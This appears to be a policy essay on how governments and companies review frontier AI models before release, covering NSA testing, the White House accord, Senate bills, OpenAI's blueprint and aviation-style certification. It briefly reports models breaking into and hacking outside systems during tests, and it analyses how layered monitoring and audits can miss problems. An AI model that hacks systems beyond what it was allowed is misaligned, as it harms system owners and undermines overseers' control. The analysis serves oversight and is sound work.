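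Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test questions, a developer could train a model to fail them, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency considers most dangerous. But the government could publish the deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, the appeals process and the criteria for trusted partners without creating either risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies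 would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organisation performs.

The proposed assessors already work for some of the government agencies involved, so they are more independent of AI companies than of the government. They would still be useful if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose the NSA and a research centre each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of dangerous models will get past both. If the centre only reruns the NSA's tests, the figure stays close to 20%.

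American officials also asked that US agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute does. If a company has six weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and American testers take the first 30 days, the institute has 12 days left and must either test less or have the company delay the release. Testing in parallel would avoid that choice. The institute's report on Claude Mythos 5 showed that a second government's tests are worth having.

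### The White House accord

By September, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI.

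Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
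- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

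As written, the accord covers more than the executive order. It applies during training as well as after release, and it includes biological and chemical risks. It is also directly relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, because a team assigned to check OpenAI's monitoring ought to have noticed that the monitoring excluded the models in cybersecurity tests.

The board committee could also help when executives dismiss safety warnings. Basu writes that while the executives were in Washington, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the people who run and check the controls report to independent directors, so a warning can reach someone with authority over the executives who dismissed it.

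Four layers may protect less than four independent ones would, because the later layers depend partly on what the first one records. If each layer independently caught half of all problems, about 6% (0.5^4) would get past all four. But if the monitoring fails to record half of the problems, and the internal team, the auditor and the directors look only at its records, at least half get through. An auditor should therefore run some tests that don't rely on the company's logs.

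The accord also doesn't make release conditional on any of the four layers. A company could launch the day after its directors learned about an unsolved problem, provided that somebody fixed it afterwards.

### The bills in the Senate

Two weeks before the accord, senators were negotiating a much stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, said the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, so California might have lost some of SB 53 in exchange for the federal power to block models. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

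The mandatory review bill failed that same Tuesday. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Texas Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection defeats such a request, so the failure is weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted. Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the elections.

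### Whether a reviewer can say no

The companies have also proposed their own systems of review. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that published a marked-up copy of the blueprint, points out that CAISI could not block deployment. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute also wants clearer definitions, noting that there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents.

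Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI, as the reviewer, could only report what it found. That is less power than the FDA had before 1962, when it could object to a new drug.

A government reviewer that cannot block a release can still change what a company does by reporting the risks it finds. Executives who release a model after a written warning from a government laboratory will find it harder to claim later that they did not know. Customers may refuse to buy the model, and an injured person's lawyer may use the warning in court. These effects depend on the warning reaching someone outside the company, so a reviewer without a veto has a particular need to publish.

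The Institute for Security and Technology argues that how much a deadline matters depends on staffing. Suppose developers submit three models a month and CAISI can evaluate two. If models can ship when the deadline passes, 12 of the year's 36 models are released without a finished evaluation. If they have to wait for approval, the queue grows to 12 models after a year, and the last of them will wait six months. The rule therefore determines whether the staff shortage harms the public or the developers. Having to wait also gives developers a strong reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget that they would otherwise lack.

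Anthropic favours rules modelled on those for aviation. In the United States, an airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, and the agency can ground the aircraft later if it proves unsafe. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer would have to fix a model that failed its review or keep it off the market, and could not treat silence from the reviewer as approval.

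Aviation also shows how a regulator with a veto can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI reviewer that relied mainly on the developer's own test results could fail in a similar way.

In his November essay, Amodei also calls for a law requiring developers to wait at least 60 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. A waiting period covers internal use, which a review at release does not, and takes little of officials' time. But it ends on schedule whatever testers have found. To create a power to refuse, the law would have to let someone extend the wait after a bad test result.

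| Arrangement | Is it mandatory? | Can a reviewer block the model? | What if the reviewer is late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | The company may release it |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | No | The company may release it |
| Review modelled on aircraft certification | Yes | Yes | The company has to wait |
| Waiting period in Amodei's essay | Yes, if it became law | Not by itself | The wait ends on schedule |

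### State approval, for and against

Most of the companies' own release reviews failed because people who wanted to launch could bypass or overrule the reviewers. A government official has no sales target and does not report to the chief executive. A national rule also addresses Anthropic's argument that a company that stops alone lets careless rivals take the lead, because it would hold back all American developers at once. It would not hold back foreign developers, such as the Chinese company whose GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos by October.

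A reviewer that is independent of the company may still have conflicts of interest. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA therefore tests models that its own staff want to use. It might approve a model too readily to get it sooner, or keep a model that is good at hacking from the public for longer than safety requires. A spy agency also benefits when some flaws in foreign software remain unfixed. The civilian agency Trahan wants would have fewer such conflicts, but it would need staff with the NSA's hacking expertise.

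Choosing customers one by one also gives officials a chance to reward friends. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports. Amodei, by contrast, is a "MAGA bogeyman", according to Basu. None of this shows that politics influenced any decision about access, and the administration restricted OpenAI's launch too, despite the donation. But if officials turned down an applicant, neither side could show whether favouritism played a part, because outsiders cannot compare the decision with the criteria. Publishing the criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends, would protect both applicants and honest officials.

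Delay is a more serious objection to a veto than to the current voluntary review. If CAISI met its deadlines as rarely as the EPA did with new chemicals, an approval rule would hold more than nine in ten models past their deadlines. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers could release the same models before anyone had finished testing them.

Frontier models, however, are much easier to keep up with than chemicals because there are so few of them. In the example with three submissions a month, CAISI would need the capacity for only one more evaluation a month to keep pace. Hiring testers to do it would cost very little compared with training the models, and developers could pay for it through a fee that does not depend on the result.

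If a review missed its deadline, the developer could offer the model to a limited number of vetted customers through an interface, and withdraw it if the review later found a problem. Releasing open weights would still require approval. The reviewer would get more time but would have to give written reasons for using it, and the developer could appeal if those reasons were poor.
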